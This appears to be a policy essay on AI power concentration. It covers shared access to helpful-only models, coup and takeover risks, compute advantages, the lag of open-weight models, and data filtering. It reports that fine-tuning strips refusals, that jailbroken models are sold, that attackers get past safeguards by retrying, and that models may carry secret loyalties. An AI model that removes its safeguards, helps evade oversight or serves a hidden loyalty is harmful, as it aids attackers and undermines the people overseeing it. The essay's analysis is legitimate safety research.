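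Equal access to AI doesn't help much if one person controls the government. Filan asked why a president's opponents couldn't use their own AI against an army of robots loyal to the president. Davidson replied that they couldn't install it on the robots, because the government owns them and chooses their software. An AI adviser may recognise a coup early and still be unable to stop it. Forethought therefore also proposes sharing decisions, through independent company boards, contracts that let companies and governments veto dangerous projects, and limits on how many weapons anyone commands.

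### When more holders means less harm

More holders means more people who could misuse a capability as well as more who could stop misuse. A simple calculation shows when the second effect is larger. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from Forethought. Suppose that *k* people or organisations hold a capability, that each has a probability *p* of misusing it, and that each misuse causes harm *h(k)*, which depends on how many others hold it. Then

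expected harm = k · p · h(k)

If each holder misuses the model with probability p, and each misuse does harm h(n) when n holders have access, then expected harm is p · h(1) with one holder and 100 · p · h(100) with 100. Sharing access among 100 therefore reduces expected harm only if the other holders cut the harm from each misuse by a factor of more than 100.

The table below uses a *p* of 1% for ordinary holders and 0.1% for vetted ones. The units of harm are arbitrary. A sole holder of hacking AI keeps the flaws it finds secret, so nobody fixes them.

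| Capability | Harm per misuse, 1 holder | Harm per misuse, 100 holders | Expected harm, 1 holder | Expected harm, 100 holders | Expected harm, 100 vetted holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political strategy | 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Finding software flaws, before repairs | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Finding software flaws, after repairs | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Pathogen design | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 500 |

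Political strategy is the strongest case for sharing. A politician whose AI is far better than everyone else's might take over a country. If a hundred rivals have the same AI, they can answer a dishonest campaign and limit it to a nuisance. The table assumes that rivals cut the harm from each misuse 500-fold, so total expected harm falls even though misuse becomes more common. But rivals may not reduce the harm much if AI persuasion works so well that people can't resist it even when they hear from both sides.

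With software flaws, the effect of sharing access changes over time. Before anyone has made repairs, a hundred holders means a hundred potential attackers and little protection, so expected harm rises from 10 to 500. Once defenders have fixed the flaws, the same AI finds little to attack, and expected harm drops to 5. This supports Forethought's advice to start with a few vetted defenders and widen access later. The plan could go wrong because some organisations take years to install repairs and others never do. The Stimson Center warns that focusing on keeping advanced models from bad actors may divert money and attention from upgrading such organisations' systems.

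Pathogen design is the worst case. Other holders might use their AI to develop a vaccine or detect an outbreak sooner, but they can't recall a virus that is already spreading. Even if their efforts halve the harm, a hundred holders still produce fifty times the expected harm of one. Vetting that cuts *p* tenfold isn't enough, because to break even, each of the hundred would have to be fifty times less likely to misuse the capability than the original holder, which means a *p* of 0.02%.

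Public access makes this worse, because even if only one user in a million would misuse a pathogen designer, a hundred million users would include a hundred who would. Davidson ranked coups above AI-enabled bioterrorism partly because, as he told AXRP, very few people want to kill everyone, whereas many want more power. He hadn't compared the two risks in depth.

Vetting lowers *p* only if it is done well, and the vetting of Anthropic's contractors often wasn't. Most holders are also organisations, so *p* has to include the chance that an employee misuses the model or that someone steals it. A large ministry with poor security may be a riskier holder than a small laboratory with good security, even if the minister is trustworthy.

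The calculation also holds *p* fixed, but *p* may depend on the number of holders. Forethought suspects that many people would seize power only if they happened to get the opportunity. A sole holder always has that opportunity, while one of a hundred holders would know that an attempt would probably fail. If so, sharing reduces the temptation as well as the damage, and the hundredfold requirement is too strict for capabilities that help with a coup. There is no similar reason to expect sharing to deter a terrorist who wants to release a virus.

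A company can also add overseers without adding holders. If outsiders can read the records of how someone uses a pathogen designer but can't use it themselves, they lower that person's *p* while *k* stays at one. For the most dangerous biology, this may be the better way to prevent abuse by a sole holder. The overseers would have to be able to intervene, and the records would need protection because they could contain a pathogen's design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe and that much depends on accountability and on whether others can contest decisions.

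### Leaders who remove the checks

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to end the sharing first. Forethought accepts this possibility but thinks the checks would still help. A government can't change the terms of a contract with an AI company by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their access or their say in decisions. As Davidson argued about guardrails, checks that barely slow anyone's work are more likely to survive, and many leaders would never attempt a coup if they first had to dismantle several checks.

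Forethought also appeals to self-interest. Nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to agree now that no one should be able to. Once someone is clearly about to win, they have much less reason to keep the agreement, so the protections have to be in place before then.

The argument about contracts looks weaker in the later Forethought article, which notes that companies are badly placed to monitor how governments use their models. Government contracts often forbid companies to keep any data, and much of the work is secret. Davidson had already told AXRP that a few competing companies might struggle to refuse if a government demanded models without guardrails. Legislators could step in, but they often lack access to the systems and the expertise to examine them.

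The article therefore proposes checks by the other branches of government. It suggests that Congress add rules on AI to the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year, require agencies to log their use of AI, and have suspicious activity reported automatically to committees or courts. A president would find such laws harder to remove than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the executive could rescind at any time. The article also suggests that legislators and judges use advanced AI themselves, extending the 2025 proposal to the people whose job is to check the executive.

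Laws still need people or machines that will enforce them. The article gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An AI that simply obeys its commander wouldn't provide that check. Introducing an interview with Hadshar, Qureshi quotes her related worry that checks developed over centuries to work at human speed may not work when one side has a vast and very fast AI workforce. For example, a court might take a year to rule on a plan that can be carried out in a week. Giving judges better AI would shorten the delay, but they would still need time to hear both sides.

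### One secure project or several

Forethought argues that a single national project would have no rivals to check it, though it accepts that the project could be more secure than several companies with the same dangerous models, as supporters expect. Nobody outside the project would know enough to examine its models for secret loyalties, and its own AI couldn't be trusted to examine them. The project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it wouldn't be competing for customers. If the army and the government relied on it, one hidden flaw would affect both.

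Davidson gave a more qualified answer on the AXRP podcast. He thinks a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the present situation, because company leaders and a government that wants unrestricted models now face so few constraints. He would still prefer several companies under strict regulation. The disagreement is therefore partly about what kind of central project a government would build. A government that built one in a crisis might give one official wide powers and promise to add oversight later.

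For that reason, the later Forethought article recommends preparing a plan in advance. The plan would include a board with members from several institutions, compulsory outside audits, and an expiry date after which the project's powers lapse unless lawmakers renew them. The 2025 report adds that the legislature could approve senior appointments and that several private companies could sell access to the project's models. These measures would restore some of the independence that merging the companies removed, though everyone with access would still depend on one underlying model.

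### Holders who collude

Sharing access does little good if the holders work together. If the leaders of five organisations with the same AI agree to divide power among themselves, they amount to one group with exclusive access. In the calculation above, *k* would fall back towards one and the harm per misuse would rise again.

Forethought's partial answer is to divide AI development among separate teams and have several people review the code, though it admits that two people could still conspire to approve something harmful. Davidson argues that if one company's model turns out to be secretly loyal, that isn't a strong reason to suspect a rival company's separately built model of being part of the same plot. A larger conspiracy is also more likely to leak, at least while it needs human employees.

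*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) gives a more exact test of whether dividing power helps. It helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering from an attempted takeover. Mathematicians call this a hitting-set problem. You list the people or bodies that each recovery path needs, then look for the smallest group that includes at least one from each path, because that group could block every path by colluding.

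Suppose, as an illustration, that a country has three ways to reverse a takeover:

- Company A and the legislature cut off the plotters' access to AI.
- Company B and the courts expose the plot and order arrests.
- Company A and the army shut down the plotters' robots.

Five bodies take part, but companies A and B can block all three paths by themselves. They could still do so if the army had a second copy of company B's model. Adding a fourth path that needs only a foreign ally and an independent inspector would force the plotters to win over a third body.

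Safety depends less on the number of holders than on how many of them would have to collude and how likely they are to do so. Two companies with the same large investor might reach an agreement easily. A governing party and its main opponents would find it harder, since each would expect to be the other's first target. This is a good reason to include opposition parties and foreign governments among the holders of strategic AI, as Forethought recommends, even though they may be the holders a government least wants.

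## Why compute makes the largest systems matter most

Giving an opposition party the same helpful-only model as the president does little to balance their power if the president can run it on a hundred times as many chips. Compute gives power in two ways. Training compute produces a better model, and inference compute allows more copies, more speed or longer reasoning.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, compares pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving them more time to do the job, in the 2025 interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*. A model that answers at once is like an employee who has to dictate a report in one go. With ten times as much inference compute, the model can draft the report, criticise it and rewrite it before anyone sees it.

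### What more compute buys

Developers measure pretraining progress by a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Ord calculates from the published trends that halving this error takes about a million times as much training compute. The error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, so 70 times as much compute cuts it by only about a fifth. But small cuts in error can bring large gains in ability. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4, and users noticed a big improvement both times.

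More inference compute can also turn a poor score into a good one. OpenAI's o1 model solved about 20% of a set of visual puzzles. A preview of its successor, o3, solved about 80% using roughly a thousand times as much compute per puzzle, an average gain of 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, noted that o3 may have been no more efficient than o1, in which case the whole gain came from the extra compute.

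For each puzzle, o3 made 1,024 attempts, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and gave the answer that came up most often. Ord thinks this cost tens of thousands of dollars per puzzle, though the interview's summary says only "more than $1,000". A person would do the same puzzle for less than $5. These figures are for one early reasoning model on one kind of puzzle, so we can't use them to estimate how much a bigger budget would improve a political strategy.

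Voting on answers works only if the right answer is also the most common one. Some tasks don't need a vote because anyone can check the result. For example, an exploit either gets into the target system or doesn't. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, and success is almost certain with a thousand. In practice, extra attempts help less because copies of one model often make the same mistakes, and they don't help at all if the task is beyond the model. Someone also has to pick out the best attempt, and nobody has a quick way to do that for a thousand campaign plans.

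Ord expects inference costs to end the period when anyone could use the best AI for about $20 a month. He worries less about rich customers than about AI companies, which could spend "a million times" the usual inference compute on something important to them. A government could do the same. Neither would have to sell the result, so outsiders might not know what the model could do with that much compute.

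### How many copies each person can run

Suppose one copy of a model needs 8 chips. Someone who rents 80 chips can run 10 copies. An executive who directs 1% of a company's million chips, or 10,000 chips, can run 1,250 copies, which is 125 times as many. These numbers are invented, and real models vary widely in how many chips they need.

A team of 1,250 copies probably won't do 125 times as much useful work as a team of 10. Copies duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results and spend time coordinating. A simple way to allow for this is to make useful output proportional to the number of copies raised to some power between 0 and 1. The executive's advantage then depends on that power:

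| Power | How output grows with copies | Executive's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In full proportion | 125-fold |
| 0.75 | Somewhat more slowly | 37-fold |
| 0.5 | With the square root | 11-fold |
| 0.25 | Very slowly | 3-fold |
| 0 | Not at all | None |

Searching millions of files for security flaws should come near the top of the table, because each copy can search different files. Work in which each step depends on the one before should come near the bottom, because more copies don't help much, though faster chips or longer reasoning might. The square root is a convenient middle case, and no experiment has shown that it is right.

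Even an 11-fold advantage is large. Davidson suggested in The Cognitive Revolution interview that automation could take AI research from perhaps 1,000 top researchers to millions of automated ones. If output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousandfold increase would still give about 32 times the output. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of an AI by 2030, if each were as good as a human expert and used no more computation than a human brain. These are big assumptions, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, one company would still have between 1 million and 10 million AI workers.

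The renter can make up for having fewer copies by taking longer. Ten copies can search in 125 days what 1,250 copies search in one day. A search that slow is no use if the executive acts on the second day, but it may be good enough for a criminal who is in no hurry.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The amount added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so anyone who stops buying chips will soon have a much smaller share. Counting chips can also understate the gap in computing power, because newer chips may run models faster by more than their raw speed suggests.

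### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models show roughly what people outside the leading companies can use without permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag behind closed models with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days between them.

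On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer published the weights on 4 November, and it kept growing because no better open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier lags were similar, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

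Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out unreleased models. An AI company's leaders can use those models too, so their real lead over the public is probably longer.

Open models lag further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was about level with closed models released in March and April. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out in those two months, scored 157 and 162, and the leading models in October scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

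In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The Decoder adds that the open models did this work at a fraction of the cost, so a fixed budget buys more attempts with them.

A model can trail by only a few months and still be much less capable. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. In July, British and American government testers examined its hacking skills for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

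The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. An undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

These lags count against the view that the biggest training budget must win. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert writes that he was surprised the top closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. He thinks closed models are often more useful than open ones with similar scores, which would partly explain this. But the evidence that more training compute produces a growing lead is mixed. The advantage from inference compute doesn't depend on such a lead, because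 it exists even when both sides have the same model.

### Why the same lag can matter more

A lag in months can be misleading when the pace of progress changes. The gap in capability is roughly the pace multiplied by the lag:

gap = v · L

where *v* is how much the best models improve each month and *L* is the lag in months. If *v* doubles and the lag stays at three months, the gap is as large as a six-month lag used to be. This has some practical importance now, since the evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025.

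Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, which corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would correspond to about 16 points.

Open models' lag in months can shrink even while the gap in capability grows. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell from around eight months to around five and a half, taking the middle of each range. If the pace of progress had doubled over that time, five and a half months would equal eleven at the old pace, and open models would have fallen further behind in capability. AISI didn't measure the pace in this way, so the doubling is only an illustration.

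### Contests and thresholds

An advantage in compute matters most in contests, such as elections, lawsuits and races to develop better AI, where success depends on being stronger than someone else. Economists often model a contest by setting each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. Under that model, an executive with an 11-fold advantage in output over a single renter wins about 92% of the time, and one with a 125-fold advantage wins more than 99%.

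If a hundred renters pooled their chips, they could run 1,000 copies against the executive's 1,250. Under the square-root rule, the executive's chance of winning falls to about 53%. This supports Forethought's case for sharing access, but only if the renters notice the danger in time and agree on what to do. An opposition party that can use only open-weight models has a harder task, because it is short of chips and its model is months older.

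More compute may not help much in a contest if there is a limit to how well the task can be done. Forethought admits that it isn't clear how far AI will surpass people at politics and strategy. If a very good campaign adviser is already close to the best possible one, the executive's extra 1,240 copies may add little. But those copies could write to every voter individually, which ten copies couldn't do, so scale may matter even if the advice doesn't improve.

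For other harms, the weakest model that can help an attacker succeed matters more than the largest system. Someone who wants to make a known pathogen, for example, only needs a model that can help with the difficult steps, and it makes no difference to them that a company has a much better one.

For example, in a 2026 Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to write working attacks on six releases of Mozilla's Firefox browser (Lee 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Mozilla's corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update, so the model could study the fixes and work out how to attack browsers that didn't have them yet. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users. GLM-5.3 succeeded even though it was half a year behind the best closed models at hacking.

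A lag still helps against such harms because it gives defenders time. If a closed model can do something dangerous in April and an open one can do it in October, software makers have six months to fix flaws or find ways to send out updates faster. Extra inference compute can shorten that time. An attacker whose model succeeds once in a hundred attempts can keep trying instead of waiting for a better model, if failed attempts take little compute and go unnoticed.

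In hacking, the target determines whether relative or absolute AI capability matters. When a bank's defenders also use strong AI, the attacker's capability relative to theirs matters. A small hospital that hasn't updated its software for two years is at risk from anyone with a model above some fixed level of capability. Even if a company put every control it has on its largest system, an attacker could still use a smaller model above that level against the hospital. The claim that the largest systems matter most is therefore a good guide to concentration risk but a poor guide to proliferation risk.

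### Approval that rises with compute

Under Forethought's proposal, AI research projects that use more compute would need more approvers and a more thorough review. Small experiments could go ahead with little delay, which matters because researchers run many of them and would resent needing a committee's approval for each one.

Forethought doesn't give a scale, but a simple one might let anyone in the company use up to 1,000 chip-hours a month and require one more approver for every tenfold increase beyond that. The renter's 80 chips, running for a 30-day month, would use 57,600 chip-hours and need two approvers. The executive's 10,000 chips would use 7.2 million and need four.

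People could evade the rule by splitting one large project into many small ones, so the company would have to add up all the compute that a person or team uses for the same purpose, including what they ask colleagues to run. It would also have to choose approvers whose jobs don't depend on the person asking, because four approvals provide little protection if a chief executive can dismiss all four approvers.

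A limit on training compute alone would miss the easiest way to get a helpful-only model, which is to fine-tune away a model's refusals, because that may take very little compute. Running thousands of copies of the resulting model takes a lot, so the rule would be much stronger if it also covered inference. An employee who secretly made such a model would then still need approval to use it on a large scale. The rule would not prevent a single dangerous answer, which takes almost no compute to produce.

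Forethought also wants AI companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what, and with how much compute, and to publish an edited version of this information. If one executive had used 1% of a company's chips all month, an auditor could ask why without knowing anything about the model's answers. When a few people control most of the inference compute, Forethought would also restrict what the AI may do for them, even if everyone has the same model. For example, the AI shouldn't help executives undermine their board's oversight.

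### Whether anyone can govern inference compute

Existing laws mostly focus on training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither attaches any duty to inference. A developer could train a model with 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds, and then improve its results through repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Ansari suggests that this might match a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations to train.

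Ansari examined twenty ways to govern inference, which either monitor how people use models, verify what a provider is running, or enforce limits. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. These fifteen may still not work as regulation, because a company may have built the technology for billing or security and never tested it against someone determined to get round it. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed with five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

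Companies that rent out chips are an obvious place to start. They know who their customers are, and some researchers want the law to make them check, as banks must. Checks are harder for inference than for training, because a provider handles a huge number of small requests, many sent by software. Reading the requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than recording a few long training runs. A rule based on how many chips each customer uses would avoid some of that intrusion, but a customer could split the work among several accounts.

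These controls work best on people who rent from someone else. Ansari finds that they are adequate only when the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium ability to evade them. None is adequate against a government with strong technical capabilities that runs the model itself, since it could lie about which model it is using or tamper with the evidence. Fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, and most of the other controls don't reach people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

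A cloud provider could therefore limit the renter with 80 chips fairly easily. Limiting the executive with 10,000 would be much harder, because the executive helps run the company that would have to enforce the limit. Technical controls could still record how much compute the executive uses, but someone outside the company would need the legal power to see those records and stop the work.

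## Open-weight models, whose guardrails anyone can remove

A company that publishes a model's weights in practice gives everyone a helpful-only version. The safeguards on the company's own computers don't apply to downloaded copies, and further training can remove the model's refusals.

### Why refusals don't last

Refusal training mostly affects how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. A little more training can remove the wrapper and make those abilities accessible again.

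Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, and others have tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning had undone every such method within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. People can also remove a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a business might adapt a model to its own documents, one of the best existing safeguards quickly stopped working.

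Most people couldn't remove a model's refusals themselves, but one skilled person can do it and share the altered copy with everyone else. Underground marketplaces already sell jailbroken and custom models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). But removing refusals doesn't add knowledge, so a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous still can't explain how to do it.

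### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, therefore tried removing dangerous biology from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They flagged every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. In another version, a classifier checked the flagged documents used in the last part of training so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

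The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biology that could help with weapons. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, in 10,000 steps. They substantially resisted this training, withstanding more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best earlier safeguards.

This is a large improvement, but the attack still used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would find it harder to get good text than to pay for computing. The fairly harmless dataset and test questions used in these experiments cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. The researchers admit that nobody knows much about how the effort of collecting such material relates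 to the harm it could do.

An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A further safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes text on the forbidden subject, prevented this. But no safeguard they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They point out that someone who has the passage could simply read it. That may be less reassuring with a stronger model, which could explain the passage and correct the reader's mistakes.

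Removing whole documents also throws away harmless text, such as the rest of a long sports article that contains one paragraph on surgery. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model did about as well as chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, though frontier models are far larger than any in the experiment.

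In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that made the model worse at the unwanted subject. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, but for medicine they sometimes adjusted the weights to increase them. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one on medical papers, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

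Developers could also put sensitive knowledge in removable modules, as GRAM does, and publish the weights without those modules. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method that produces two models from one training run. A developer could publish the version without the dangerous knowledge and give the other to vetted users. The researchers tested only small models and measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show what the models could help someone do.

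There is less evidence from models in use. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of some viruses out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers later improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been if it had been trained on them from the start, so we can't tell how much protection remained after the fine-tuning.

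### What filtering can't do

Filtering removes knowledge but doesn't make a model less willing to help, so a filtered model without refusals is still a helpful-only model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Like GRAM, filtering would also leave a model able to help with strategy and persuasion.

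Developers would also struggle to filter out hacking knowledge without depriving defenders of it. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that people need the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it, just as doctors can't learn to treat poisonings without also learning how to poison.

Filtering also gives developers power over what users can learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that the same techniques could remove historical events or political views. Someone could also tamper with public data to affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. These risks are a reason for developers to let outsiders check what they filter, especially if governments start to require filtering, but they aren't a strong reason to keep pathogen research in the training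 data.

### Howard's case for open release

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, thinks restricting models is itself dangerous. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to proposals to license the development of the most capable models. He argues that a powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to stop people from using the model directly and offer them a limited service such as ChatGPT instead.

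The people who run that service still have the full model. Howard argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten society, these people will have far more power than everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

He also expects people who want power to steal the weights, bribe or blackmail someone who has access, or get a job that gives them access. Rich companies and governments can train their own models. Restricting access would therefore leave the strongest AI with large organisations and thieves, while people who obeyed the rules would get a weaker version.

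Howard would instead give everyone the full model. He thinks most people would use it to create and protect, and that experts around the world would help find and counter threats. He would regulate harmful uses, mainly by holding people liable for the damage they do. He would also secure equipment, such as DNA printers, that could help someone make a pathogen.

Howard's warning about companies has held up well, since they do keep helpful-only models and their published rules for internal access are thin. But that doesn't mean everyone should have such a model. Most people's good intentions don't help much if one person can release a virus that nobody can take back, and the threat of liability may not deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people. Open release also equalises power less than he hoped, because open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones and AI companies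 have far more chips.

### The argument in 2026

Anthropic and the US government each restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, argued afterwards that businesses and countries had more reason to invest in open alternatives, now that they knew a single company or government could cut off their AI at short notice. He compared this to China's push to make its own chips after the United States limited its supply.

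Ng also objected to Anthropic's limits on using Fable to develop competing language models, which he saw as a way to hinder rivals in the name of safety. However, he accepted that some restrictions, such as those on hacking and biological weapons, seemed well justified. Nobody can enforce such restrictions on published weights, so his argument is stronger for models without those dangerous abilities than for the most capable ones.

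In July the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, led US companies to campaign against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Outsiders can study an open model and may find problems that its developer missed.

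The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* repeats Howard's point that access would be unequal, since Anthropic would presumably keep unrestricted use of its own models while the public would not have it. The article also argues that Anthropic's guardrails drive security researchers to open models, because they can't do their tests on the guarded ones.

Many of the letter's signers would profit from cheap open models, just as Anthropic profits from selling access to closed ones. These interests are a reason to examine both sides' claims carefully, but they don't show whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

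### Testing before release

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Some US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei said doing so wouldn't prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

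He does think that open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. He wants mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. His main concern, though, is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and keep it secret, so he also wants to limit China's access to advanced chips.

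Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about defence. He thinks wide access could help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He doesn't claim to know this, and wants tests to settle it. But tests of a model can answer only part of the question, because the outcome also depends on how quickly people can make vaccines or repair software.

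Tests of open-weight models should also assume that someone will remove the guardrails. A tester needs to examine a helpful-only version, fine-tune it on the missing subject, and supply relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues warn that even these tests show only the least an attacker could achieve, since someone else may find a better method.

If a closed model fails, its developer can add a classifier or limit who uses it. The developer of an open-weight model has to make changes that will survive tampering, or keep the weights private. Amodei mentions research on removable modules as a promising approach. The American Conservative warns that mandatory testing, along with Amodei's proposed crackdown on large-scale copying of closed models' outputs, could greatly slow the development of open models. That slowdown would be easier to justify if the rules applied only to very capable models,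 and Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt weaker ones.

### What attackers do with open models

Attackers already use open-weight models. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC had forecast in 2025 that most groups behind such attacks would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

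CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who connect security-testing software to a cheap open model, or to a closed one through an illegal reseller. The model then searches a target's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tries to exploit them in quick succession. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers broke into the systems of others.

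Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said many groups get good results even with older open models, such as China's DeepSeek. These models' safeguards are easy to overcome, sometimes just by starting a new session and trying again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given very basic instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike nonetheless signed the letter supporting open weights.

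*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses were new. Organisations could have fixed many of them earlier, and the agency judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect because they generated a lot of activity, though the NCSC warned that this could change if attackers build stealthier tools.

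This is fairly good evidence that society can live with wide access to models of this level, if organisations protect themselves. Nobody can withdraw the models already released, and if new releases stopped, attackers would still have old models and illegal resellers. Installing updates and removing forgotten accounts would probably do more good. The NCSC's account doesn't separate the effect of open models from that of resold access, so we can't tell from it how many attacks open weights made possible.

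These attacks still harm organisations with poor security, such as small hospitals, and cheap AI makes those organisations more practical targets. David Chismon of the NCSC also warns that attackers benefit sooner than defenders, who can't yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This counts against the letter's claim about defence, at least in the short term.

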